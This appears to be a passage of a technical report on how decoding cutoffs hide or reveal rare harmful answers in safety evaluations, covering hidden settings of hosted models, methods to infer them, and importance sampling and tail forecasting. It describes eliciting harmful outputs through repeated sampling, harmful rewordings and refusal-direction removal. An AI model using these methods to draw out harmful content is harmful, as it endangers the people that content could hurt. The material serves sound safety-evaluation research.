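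The same limit applies to the main finding of Islam and colleagues. Formal journalistic Bengali led to fully or partly harmful answers 63.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for casual messages. If one token decides each response, a change of style that raises the probability of a harmful answer from 5% to 45% leaves the response harmless, while a change from 49% to 51% makes it harmful. The direction of the effect is credible because it appears across many prompts, but its measured size depends on how many prompts were near 50%. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they don't account for responses that greedy decoding never produces.

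Calling the variation noise is also questionable. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 10% of its responses, those responses are part of its behaviour, and ordinary users will encounter them. Evaluators who want repeatable results can draw many samples and publish the random seed, which vLLM lets them set. This takes more computation but preserves information about behaviours that occur in fewer than 50% of responses.

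### The case for recommended settings

The recommended settings are a better choice for an evaluator who wants to know what ordinary users will see. Popular server programs load them automatically, so many people who use an open-weight model will get them without knowing it. A measured rate of zero under those settings can be good news for those users, even if the settings themselves exclude the behaviour. Klerings and colleagues counted the best of ten attempts because a real attacker can try more than once.

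But the result then applies to the model and its settings file together. A developer could reduce the measured rate of harmful answers by changing top-p from 0.95 to 0.8 in the file, without further safety training. At temperature 0.7, this would raise the two-token threshold from 11.3% to 27.5%. The change would make the model safer for people who keep the defaults, but presenting it in a benchmark as better safety training would be wrong.

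Recommended settings are also a poor basis for comparing different models or successive versions of one model. If the recommendation changes between two versions, the evaluator can't tell from the two rates how much the model itself changed. Running both versions with the same settings avoids this, although a shared cutoff can still hide changes in the probability of tokens it excludes.

### The case for the full distribution

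Sampling at temperature 1 with no cutoff avoids both problems. It removes the threshold, and the measured rates reflect what the model learned, so evaluators can compare them across model families and checkpoints.

The main objection to sampling from the full distribution is that few people use a model this way, and its responses may be worse. Errors from unlikely tokens build up over a long response, and reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. A model that begins to give harmful instructions may drift into nonsense, which a judge would count as harmless. For behaviours that require a long, coherent answer, the full distribution can therefore give a lower rate than a light cutoff. This may be less of a problem for some current models than it was for GPT-2. Gemma-3's recommended settings, for example, leave the temperature at 1, and their top-p cutoff discards at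 most 5% of the probability at each position, although top-k may remove more.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by drawing the first few tokens from the full distribution and the rest with the recommended settings. This keeps rare openings possible and usually gives a readable answer, but it can still hide behaviours that start later.

For open-weight models, the full distribution matters even if almost nobody uses it by default. Users can remove the cutoff by changing one or two values, and some may do so for an innocent reason, such as writing more varied fiction. Someone who wants a harmful answer can try many combinations of settings and keep the one that works best. A rate measured with the recommended cutoff is therefore not an upper limit on the rate people can reach by changing the settings. A single run with the full distribution doesn't give an upper limit either, because a temperature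 above 1 can make a rare answer even more common.

A claim that a model is safe with its default settings should be tested with those settings, but testing whether training removed a behaviour requires sampling from the full distribution. A developer releasing open weights has reason to make both claims and could publish how often the behaviour occurs in each test. Readers also need to know the temperature, the cutoffs, the software version and whether the program loaded the default settings from the model's file. Evaluators of open-weight models can find all of this out, but those who test a hosted model may have to rely on what the provider discloses.

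## Hosted models whose cutoff is not disclosed

A hosted model runs on a company's servers. Users send it a prompt and get text back. Any cutoff the company uses takes effect before the text leaves the servers. An outside evaluator can't see the cutoff settings and may not be able to change them.

### What Anthropic lets users set

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has gradually taken away users' control over temperature, top-p and top-k. Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted temperature and top-p in the same request. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, released in autumn 2025, Anthropic told users to set only one of the two. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and Opus 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Sonnet 5, released in June, does the same. In August, Anthropic also removed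 the three settings from its Python library.

According to Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, models released after Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and any value of top-k causes an error. The permitted values exist so that some older programs keep working. An evaluator can therefore request a top-p of 1, which would normally mean no top-p cutoff, but the response doesn't confirm that the value had any effect. The evaluator also can't set top-k to switch it off.

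Anthropic may not use a hidden cutoff, and the defaults for Claude on Amazon's cloud suggest at most a very light one. AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.999 and no top-k. With those values, the two-token entry threshold is 0.1%, so the harmful answer in the worked example could appear from the first checkpoint, where its probability was 0.25%. However, the list covers Claude models in general, and the defaults for Opus 4.7 and later may differ. The settings alone can't rule out a stricter cutoff.

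Evaluators who want to vary the settings can still use some older models, such as Opus 4.6, but these won't be available forever. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. Researchers can apply for continued access to some retired models.

People who want harmful answers can't remove the cutoff either, as they could with an open-weight model, so a structural zero protects every customer with the same settings for as long as the company keeps them. Suppose the company raised top-p from 0.9 to 0.99 without announcing it. In the two-token example at temperature 1, a harmful answer with a probability of 5% would go from never appearing to appearing in 5% of responses. An outsider could easily mistake this for a change in the model.

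### What the interface returns

An evaluator could answer most of their questions with token probabilities, but Anthropic's Ruby reference lists no request field for them. Without these probabilities, the evaluator can't use teacher forcing to calculate how likely a harmful answer is.

Evaluators may also be unable to choose how a response begins. Some Claude models support prefill, which lets the user write the first words of a response and have the model continue from there. This would let an outside evaluator test what follows a rare first token. But Fable 5, released in June 2026, returns an error for prefill requests, and Haiku 5.5 can do so too.

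A safety classifier, a separate program that checks requests and responses and can block them, can also cause a zero. On Fable 5, the interface labels a blocked response as a refusal and may name a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". Evaluators should count these responses separately, because the model might have given the harmful answer without the classifier.

### Settings that an intermediary drops

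Many researchers reach hosted models through an intermediary, which can hide the restriction. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Opus 4.7 without warning the user, so the request succeeds where Anthropic's own interface would return an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives an example request with temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50, and says that none of them has any effect.

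A researcher who used OpenRouter to test one of these models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 would get three sets of responses from the same distribution. The harmful-answer rates would be nearly equal, and the researcher might conclude that temperature doesn't affect the model's safety. The researcher can check for this by asking for the same short story ten times at temperature 0. Rounding can cause small differences, but ten unrelated stories would show that the model isn't using greedy decoding.

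Other companies have different rules. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, say that OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 offered three decoding methods and returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. An example in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a programming library, sends a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9 to a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this doesn't prove that Google's servers apply those values. Rules can change from one model to the next, as Anthropic's did, so evaluators need to check the provider's documentation for the exact model they are testing.

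### Inferring the cutoff from outputs

An outsider can sometimes work out a cutoff from the text alone. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, start from prompts with many answers that should be about equally likely. If a model that should choose evenly among the 26 letters of the alphabet only ever gives 10 of them, a cutoff may be removing the rest. Their method has five steps:

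1. Choose two prompts for which other language models give a known, fairly even distribution over the next token. The two should differ greatly in how many answers are plausible, such as a list of random adverbs and a sentence that ends just before the name of a month.
2. Send each prompt many times and keep only the first token of each response.
3. Count the different tokens. Under top-k sampling, the count can never exceed $k$, and it reaches $k$ with enough samples.
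4. Compare the two counts. If they match, and even the rarest token has appeared at least twice for each prompt, the count is the estimate of $k$.
5. If the counts still differ after many samples, reject top-k. To estimate $p$, take the known distribution for each prompt and add up the probabilities of its most likely tokens, including as many tokens as appeared in the responses. Then average the results for the two prompts.

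Suppose one prompt has 26 equally likely answers and another has 500.

| Cutoff | Different answers to the first prompt | Different answers to the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 21 | 400 |

A count of 21 out of 26 means that $p$ is above 20/26 (76.9%) and at most 21/26 (80.8%). Ippolito and colleagues use the upper limit, so their estimates tend to be slightly too high.

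Tests of the method used open models whose settings could be controlled. For 100 values of $k$ between 1 and 500, the estimate for GPT-2 XL was exactly right 44% of the time and within 5 of the true value 80% of the time. For BLOOM-3B, it was never exactly right but was within 5 in 71% of cases. The method worked best for $k$ below 300. Estimates of $p$ depended heavily on which model supplied the known distribution. Using GPT-3 as that model improved the estimates for GPT-3 but made them worse for the other models.

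The researchers then applied the method to versions of ChatGPT from December 2022 and January 2023. Four prompts, about months, dates, a 20-sided die and a 100-sided die, gave estimates of $p$ from 0.74 to 0.86, averaging 0.81. If that average was right and the temperature was 1, the two-token entry threshold was 19%. The threshold would be 26% for the lowest estimate and 14% for the highest. The researchers couldn't check the result because OpenAI did not disclose its settings.

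Naseh and colleagues' method can also detect temperature and combinations of settings. It requires the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens before any temperature or cutoff is applied. An evaluator might get these from the interface or from an open copy of the model. A cutoff divides both probabilities by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change, whereas temperature raises the ratio to the power $1/T$. In the five-token example from the start, A is twice as probable as B. If A appears four times as often as B in the samples, then $2^{1/T} = 4$ and the temperature is 0.5.

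Testers can then find the cutoff from how often a token appears. At temperature 1, dividing A's original probability, 0.50, by its measured share of the samples, 0.556, gives 0.90, the total probability of the tokens the cutoff kept.

The number of queries needed depends on the prompt. Under top-k sampling, if the retained tokens were equally likely, seeing all of them would take about 120 queries on average for $k = 30$ and 519 for $k = 100$. Real prompts take more queries because the lowest-ranked tokens are rarely sampled. The full attack by Naseh and colleagues still cost only between $0.80 and $40 on the four versions of GPT-3. The researchers had added their own decoding methods to the models, so they could check their estimates, but they did not test a live commercial service.

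### Excluded or merely unlucky

A token that never appears may be a structural zero or only a sampling zero. Suppose that each of $m$ tokens has a probability of $q$ without a cutoff. To keep the chance of missing any of them at or below $\alpha$, the evaluator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\alpha/m)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

samples. The table uses $\alpha = 5\%$.

| Each token's probability without a cutoff | Samples to test one token | Samples to test 20 tokens |
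|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

When Ippolito and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the result of rolling a 20-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. They list 115 samples for this prompt, close to the 117 in the table. If all 20 numbers were equally likely, the chance of missing six or more in 115 samples would be less than one in ten trillion.

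Bad luck is therefore not a plausible explanation if the numbers really were equally likely. But if ChatGPT gave the six missing numbers a combined probability of only 1%, it would miss all six about 31% of the time without any cutoff. The estimate of $p$ also depends on how likely each number is assumed to be. If all 20 were equally likely, seeing only 14 of them would put $p$ between 0.65 and 0.70. The published estimate from this prompt is 0.79 because the researchers used an uneven distribution from a version of GPT-3 as their reference.

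Chat and reasoning training can make the probabilities of answers to such prompts very uneven. In the earlier OLMo3-7B-Think example, three random digits had 93.2% of the full distribution, which left at most 6.8% for the other seven. In 100 samples without a cutoff, at least 2.6 digits would be missing on average. An evaluator who assumed that all ten were equally likely might see only seven and wrongly estimate $p$ at 0.7.

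An even distribution is useful because temperature doesn't change it, since dividing equal scores by the same number leaves them equal. When a prompt makes some answers more likely than others, a low temperature can make the unlikely ones so rare that they seem to be excluded by a cutoff.

Other features of a hosted service can look like a cutoff. Ippolito and colleagues warn that a service may store a response and return it whenever someone repeats the prompt, which would look like greedy decoding. If a service sends requests at random to five servers, each running a different model with greedy decoding, the results could look like top-k with $k = 5$. A company may also give different users different settings, or change the settings during the test.

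### A test that needs no reference model

Another possible test for top-p uses the entry threshold. On a prompt with only two plausible answers, a model sampled at top-p 0.9 will give the less likely answer either in more than 10% of responses or in none.

An evaluator could write a hundred prompts that each have two plausible answers, with odds ranging from nearly even to very one-sided, and sample each prompt 1,000 times. Without a cutoff, the less likely answer should appear at many different rates, including low ones such as 2% or 5%. Under top-p 0.9, it should almost never appear at a rate above 0 but below 10%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the exact probabilities in advance, only that the prompts cover a wide range of them.

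A rate of 2% on several prompts would be strong evidence against top-p 0.9 at temperature 1, but not proof. Top-p 0.9 could still produce that rate if it discarded at least five other tokens, each less likely than the one that appeared. Having that many other tokens is unlikely on a prompt with only two sensible answers. The test can't detect top-k unless $k$ is 1, because any larger $k$ keeps both answers.

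### Watermarks

The counting methods assume that every sample is an independent random draw, but text watermarks may break that assumption. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words now determine which word the model picks, in place of an ordinary random number. This leaves a pattern that someone with the key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermark for Opus 4.7 and all later models.

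As Raschka understands Claude's watermark, the key and the recent tokens determine a score for each candidate token, and sampling favours candidates with good scores. When an evaluator sends the same prompt 1,000 times, the first token always follows the same words, so its candidates may get the same scores each time. A candidate with a poor score could then rarely or never appear as the first token in the 1,000 responses, even without a cutoff. Anthropic reports that the watermark did not affect the content or readability of Claude's text in internal tests, but that doesn't show whether answers to one repeated prompt still follow the model's probabilities.

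Evaluators could reduce this problem by asking the model to copy a different short sentence before each answer, so that the answer follows different words each time. Changing the sampling settings on an older model can also affect whether its text has a watermark. For example, text from Opus 4.6 may lack the watermark when the user sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, so a comparison between default and non-default settings might also compare text with and without a watermark.

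### Models that reason before they answer

Both detection methods date from 2023, when most chatbots started their visible answer straight away. Many current models write out reasoning first, and their answer depends on it. The probability of an answer $a$ is then an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

A cutoff acts on each token separately, so it doesn't directly limit $P(a)$. Suppose a model reasons its way to each of the 20 die numbers equally often, then outputs the chosen number with 99% probability. Top-p 0.9 would keep whichever number was chosen, so all 20 could appear across samples, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that there was no cutoff. The evaluator could also wrongly infer a cutoff if the reasoning nearly always leads to 17, because the other numbers may then never appear, even without one.

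Hidden reasoning is hard to avoid with Anthropic's newest models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn off that model's reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, and the interface omits the reasoning text by default. Fable 5 also always reasons, and its interface can return summaries of the reasoning but never the original text. The evaluator therefore can't see the token where the model made its choice or count the alternatives at that point.

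The 2023 methods are more useful for models that can answer without reasoning. Users can turn reasoning off on Sonnet 5, and on Opus 5 unless they have set the effort level above high. Evaluators should turn it off explicitly instead of relying on the default, because OpenRouter has described reasoning on Sonnet 5 as off by default in one version of its guide and on by default in another.

Since May 2026, Anthropic's interface has reported how many thinking tokens each response used. If the count is zero for every response to a simple prompt, the first visible token of each response is the first one the model generated, and the evaluator can use that prompt for a counting test. If only some counts are zero, keeping just those responses could bias the test, because the model might reason more often before some answers than others.

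A test that reveals the cutoff used on simple prompts may not reveal the one used on harmful prompts. Ippolito and colleagues caution that a service may use different decoding settings for different prompts, so a company could apply one cutoff to a question about dice and another to a question about weapons. For models that always reason, evaluators can still measure how often the service gives harmful answers. If they see none, they need the company's help to find out whether the cutoff makes such answers impossible or they are just rare.

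## Estimating rare harmful answers from the full distribution

An evaluator who has a model's weights can measure how often harmful answers occur in the full distribution by turning off the sampling cutoff or reading the token probabilities directly. They don't need to infer the cutoff from the model's text. The remaining obstacle is the number of responses required. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring an answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million responses.

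### One greedy response against 10,000 sampled ones

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight chat models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The requests used no tricks to get past the models' safeguards. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted responses scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

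| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two measurements differ in both the decoding method and the number of responses. Drawing more greedy responses would only have repeated the first. Switching to temperature 1 but still drawing one response would have raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of requests with a harmful answer from 1.6% to at most about 11%. In a separate test on 100 of the requests, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of them within 100 responses, and one response per request can't give a higher share on average. The rest of the rise to 74.0% came from drawing more responses at temperature 1. The same reasoning gives a limit of 5% for Phi-4 and 17%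 for Qwen2.5-7B, although estimates from 100 requests are rough.

The number of responses also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B after 100 responses but to more after 10,000, and Angell and colleagues place the change at around 1,000. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that single greedy responses make models look more robust than they are, and that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%.

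Even a sample of 10,000 responses can miss rare harmful answers. It has a 63% chance of including an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but only a 10% chance if the probability is 1 in 100,000. Olmo-3-7B may therefore still give harmful answers to the requests that drew none in the sample, especially if many users send them.

Judge errors can also inflate the count. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests with only harmless responses would appear to have a harmful one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. Even if every harmful answer counted for Olmo were a mistake, the error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, errors could explain no more than 17.9 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0 percentage points. But the judge may have made more mistakes on Llama's responses, because some were borderline.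 One that scored 0.75 offered "general information" on fake passports, warned that making one is illegal, and then began to list the steps.

### Whether a cutoff was active

Angell and colleagues report the temperature for these responses but no top-p or top-k. The top-p of 1.0 they report is for Grok-3, a separate model they used to reword the requests. The instructions in rangell's *LMTailRisk*, the study's code repository, are for generating 10,000 responses per prompt and don't set a temperature, top-p or top-k, so they don't show whether a cutoff was used. Software can add one when the user sets none, as the defaults described earlier show. If the program had loaded Llama-3's recommended top-p of 0.9, the entry threshold for the less likely of two tokens would have been 10% at temperature 1.

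The results are some evidence against such a cutoff. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11% at 100 responses to 74% at 10,000, so many requests must have had rates below about 1%. Top-p 0.9 can't produce rates that low when one token decides the response, but it can when a harmful answer depends on several uncertain tokens in a row. For example, three tokens that each have a 15% probability would together give a rate of 0.3%.

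If a cutoff was active, the published shares are probably lower than those in the full distribution. The study would still show that greedy decoding misses many harmful answers, but the cutoff could have caused some of its zeros.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests means generating more than three million responses per model. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing from a different model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

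Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the target model, the one under test, gives response $x$. Let $Q(x)$ be its probability under the sampling model, and let $h(x)$ equal 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The target's rate of harmful answers is the sum of their probabilities. Multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$r = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)$$

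The right-hand side is the average of $\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}h(x)$ over responses from the sampling model. An evaluator can therefore draw $n$ responses from that model and calculate

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The ratio $P/Q$ is the response's weight. Teacher forcing gives both probabilities, so the target model never has to generate the harmful answer itself.

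Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a refusal and two harmful answers, A and B. The table shows what 100 samples would contain if each response came up exactly as often as expected.

| Response | Target model | Sampling model | Weight | Number in 100 samples | Added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 | 50 | 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.007% | 30% | 0.000233 | 30 | 0.007% |
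| Harmful answer B | 0.003% | 20% | 0.00015 | 20 | 0.003% |

The estimate is 0.01%, the target's true rate. In practice the counts would vary by chance, and the standard error would be about 10% of the rate. To get the same precision by sampling from the target, the evaluator would need about 920,000 responses.

The savings are much smaller in practice, because no one can build such a convenient sampling model for answers hundreds of tokens long. Angell and colleagues made their sampling model by altering the target model. They averaged the target's internal activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusal. Partly removing that direction during generation made the model comply more often. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how much to remove, and applied the same settings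 to every request.

With this method, estimates from 1,000 responses per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The researchers estimate that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses overall, and say that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and helped most where those behaviours were rarest.

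The comparison is less reliable for the rarest answers. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 direct samples has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues excluded requests whose direct samples contained no harmful answer, so the lowest direct estimate in the comparison could be only 1 in 10,000, even for requests whose true rate was lower. Excluding every zero also makes it impossible to tell from the agreement whether a cutoff on the direct samples had produced structural zeros.

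Estimates that took less compute made it practical to test rewordings. Grok-3 rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated harmful-answer probability of about 1 in 8 million in its original form and 28% in its most harmful rewording. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. In the test on 100 requests, using the most harmful rewordings raised the share of requests that produced a harmful answer within 100 responses from 11% to 61%, so an evaluator who thoroughly tests only one wording can still miss most of the risk.

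### What the sampling model must be able to produce

Importance sampling works only if the sampling model can produce every harmful answer that the target can. Angell and colleagues require that the sampling model can produce every response the target can give. This stricter condition is unnecessary for estimating the harmful-answer rate alone, because harmless responses add nothing to the sum.

A cutoff on the sampling model can break this condition. In the three-response example, top-p 0.75 would keep the refusal and answer A, which together have 80% of the probability, and discard B. Answer A would then make up 37.5% of the samples, with a weight of 0.000187. The estimate would settle at 0.007%, which is 30% too low, and further samples would only confirm it. In general, the estimate converges on

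$$r - \sum_{x:\,Q(x)=0} P(x)\,h(x)$$

so it loses the whole probability of every harmful answer that the cutoff makes impossible.

The loss grows with length, because one excluded token is enough to block an answer. Suppose the excluded tokens carry 1% of the target's probability at each position. Over 150 tokens, the limit in the repository's example for harmful answers, the answers that can still be sampled would hold only about $0.99^{150}$, or 22%, of the probability, so the estimated rate would be less than a quarter of the true one. A cutoff that seems mild for generating readable text can therefore make an importance-sampling estimate far too low.

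The weights must also use the probabilities the sampler actually drew from. If the software discards B but still reports A's probability as 30% instead of 37.5%, the weight for A is too high and the estimate converges to 0.00875%. Here the mistake offsets part of the loss, but over a long response, the same mistake at every token could make the weights many times too large.

An evaluator who wants to know the rate under a particular cutoff should apply the cutoff only when calculating $P(x)$, not to the sampling model. Harmful answers that the cutoff blocks then get a weight of zero. The evaluator can use the same responses to estimate both the rate in the full distribution and the rate under, say, top-p 0.9. If the first estimate is well above zero and the second is zero, the cutoff is the likely cause of the difference.

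An answer that the sampling model can produce may still be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the sampling model gave B a probability of 0.001% instead of 20%, with the difference going to refusals. In 500 responses, B would have a 99.5% chance of not appearing, and the estimate would then be about 0.007%. If B did appear once, its weight of 3 would raise the estimate to about 0.6%, 60 times the true value. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but almost every one is wrong. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

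A response's weight is the product of the ratios for its individual tokens, so small differences build up. If the target model gives each of 150 tokens a probability 5% higher than the sampling model does, the weight is about 1,500. Angell and colleagues limited this growth in two ways. They switched from the altered model to the target after the first few tokens, so every later ratio was exactly 1. Before the switch, they could also mix some of the target's distribution into each step. With an equal mix, no token's ratio can exceed 2, so switching after ten tokens would limit the weight to about 1,000.

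The study tested only models that answer without reasoning first. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before the answer, so without an early switch the weights could vary enormously. But an early switch may be less useful for these models if the decision to comply comes late in the reasoning.

### Other ways to reach rare answers

Altering a model to refuse less requires examples of the behaviour, or at least of requests that should trigger it. Yang and colleagues instead trained the sampling model's weights, using a substitute signal for how close a response is to the rare event. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the simplest setting, where the event was particular tokens appearing in a text, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With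 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events below 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the known probability. These events are easier to check for than harmful advice, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues' method, which needs no second model, generates many responses in parallel, pauses at intervals, and copies the partial responses that look most likely to become harmful. Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each representing 1% of the probability, and two look likely to become harmful. The program replaces those two with 50 copies that represent 0.04% each, and reduces the other 98 to 50. If five of the copies end in harmful answers and none of the other responses do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. The estimate is unbiased even if the program chooses poorly which responses to copy, but it is less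 precise. Every token comes from the target model's own sampler, so a cutoff on that sampler would still produce structural zeros.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended the scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that had lost most of its refusals. They measured compliance for blends where it was common and extended the trend to the original model. If the rate were 10% with 70% of the original in the blend, 1% with 80% and 0.1% with 90%, the forecast for the original would be 0.01%. In their test, the method matched direct sampling at identifying which prompts would draw at least one harmful answer in 100,000 responses, using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling they tested drew whole responses from the altered model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and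 colleagues used. The trend, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, is an empirical finding and may not hold for other models.

### The probability of one known answer

All these methods need a judge to decide which responses are harmful. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing the harmful answer in advance. They studied 19 chemical and biological substances and wrote one sentence for each that gave away a key ingredient, method or other fact. They then generated 100,000 prompts per substance and measured each prompt's elicitation probability, meaning the probability that it produces the behaviour, in three ways:

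- **The whole sentence.** Teacher forcing gives the probability that the response is exactly the chosen sentence.
- **The keyword.** The same pass gives the probability of the sentence's most informative word, such as the ingredient, after the words that come before it.
- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers the prompt many times, and a program checks how many answers contain the keyword anywhere.

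Scoring the whole sentence and scoring only its keyword can give very different results. If the model has a 0.001% chance of writing the sentence's opening words and a 60% chance of then naming the ingredient, the keyword's probability is 60%, but the whole sentence's is at most 0.0006%. The keyword score is realistic for a user who can write the start of the model's answer, but for anyone else it greatly overstates the risk of that particular sentence.

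Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on differences between probabilities far too small to measure by sampling, such as 1 in a billion and 1 in a trillion. Applying a cutoff before reading the probabilities would set many of them to zero and erase those differences.

### From hundreds of prompts to tens of thousands

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the rate for one request, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how high the probability will be for the most dangerous of many new prompts.

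They start by converting each elicitation probability $q$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$$

The score rises with $q$ and spreads out very small probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, predicts that the highest scores will follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, then for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line:

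$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The highest score among $n$ prompts should be near the point that a share of $1/n$ exceeds, so setting $S = 1/n$ gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad q_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln q$ by the same factor. Suppose the line puts the highest probability at $10^{-6}$ for 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ for 1,000. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. At the same rate, it falls to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of 0.2%, and to 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, a probability of 1.7%. An evaluator who drew one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but could use the line to forecast a prompt with a probability above 1% among 100,000 prompts.

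Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against prompts they had held back. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the evaluation sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The table compares the method's average error with that of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

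| Quantity forecast | Average error, highest ten scores | Average error, all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

These factors are converted from the published errors, which are averages of logarithms. An average error of a factor of 50 is consistent with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten if the rest were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Large misses are most likely when the probabilities are tiny, where they have little practical effect. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it more often erred on the cautious side.

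The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual prompt can shift the forecast. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, an assumption that fails when attackers adapt to a model's refusals. Pernice and Aranguri add that the trend may reflect the variety of prompts in the set more than the model's responses to any one of them.

Angell and colleagues also used importance-sampling estimates for the reworded requests to predict risk on new prompts. They took 30% of the 7,725 requests as the evaluation set and reliably predicted the highest probabilities in the other 70%. This is a much smaller extrapolation than from 900 prompts to 90,000. They also used only the probabilities seen in the evaluation set, without fitting a line, so they could not predict a value above the highest one in that set.

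### Costs and weaknesses

| Method | Cost for one prompt | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | About 10,000 responses for a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million for 1 in 100,000 | Text only | Cost |
| Importance sampling | 500 to 1,000 responses for a rate of about 1 in 10,000, plus the work of building a sampling model | Weights | Harmful answers that the sampling model rarely gives |
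| Probability of a fixed sentence | One pass through the model | Token probabilities | Other wordings |
| Probability of a keyword | One pass through the model | Token probabilities | Assumes the answer has already begun |

Scoring the fixed sentence takes by far the least compute but, like an exact-match test for memorised text, it misses other wordings. The score is therefore a lower limit on the rate of harmful answers. It is useful for ranking prompts or following a trend, though the ranking can be wrong if some prompts lead the model to prefer a different wording.

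To test whether the forecasts still worked when any wording counted, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 for some substances. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. This was an easier test than the one with fixed sentences, because the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts and the probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred responses. Searching for a keyword can also misjudge responses, since it would count a refusal that mentions the ingredient in a safety warning as harmful and miss correct instructions that use another name for it.

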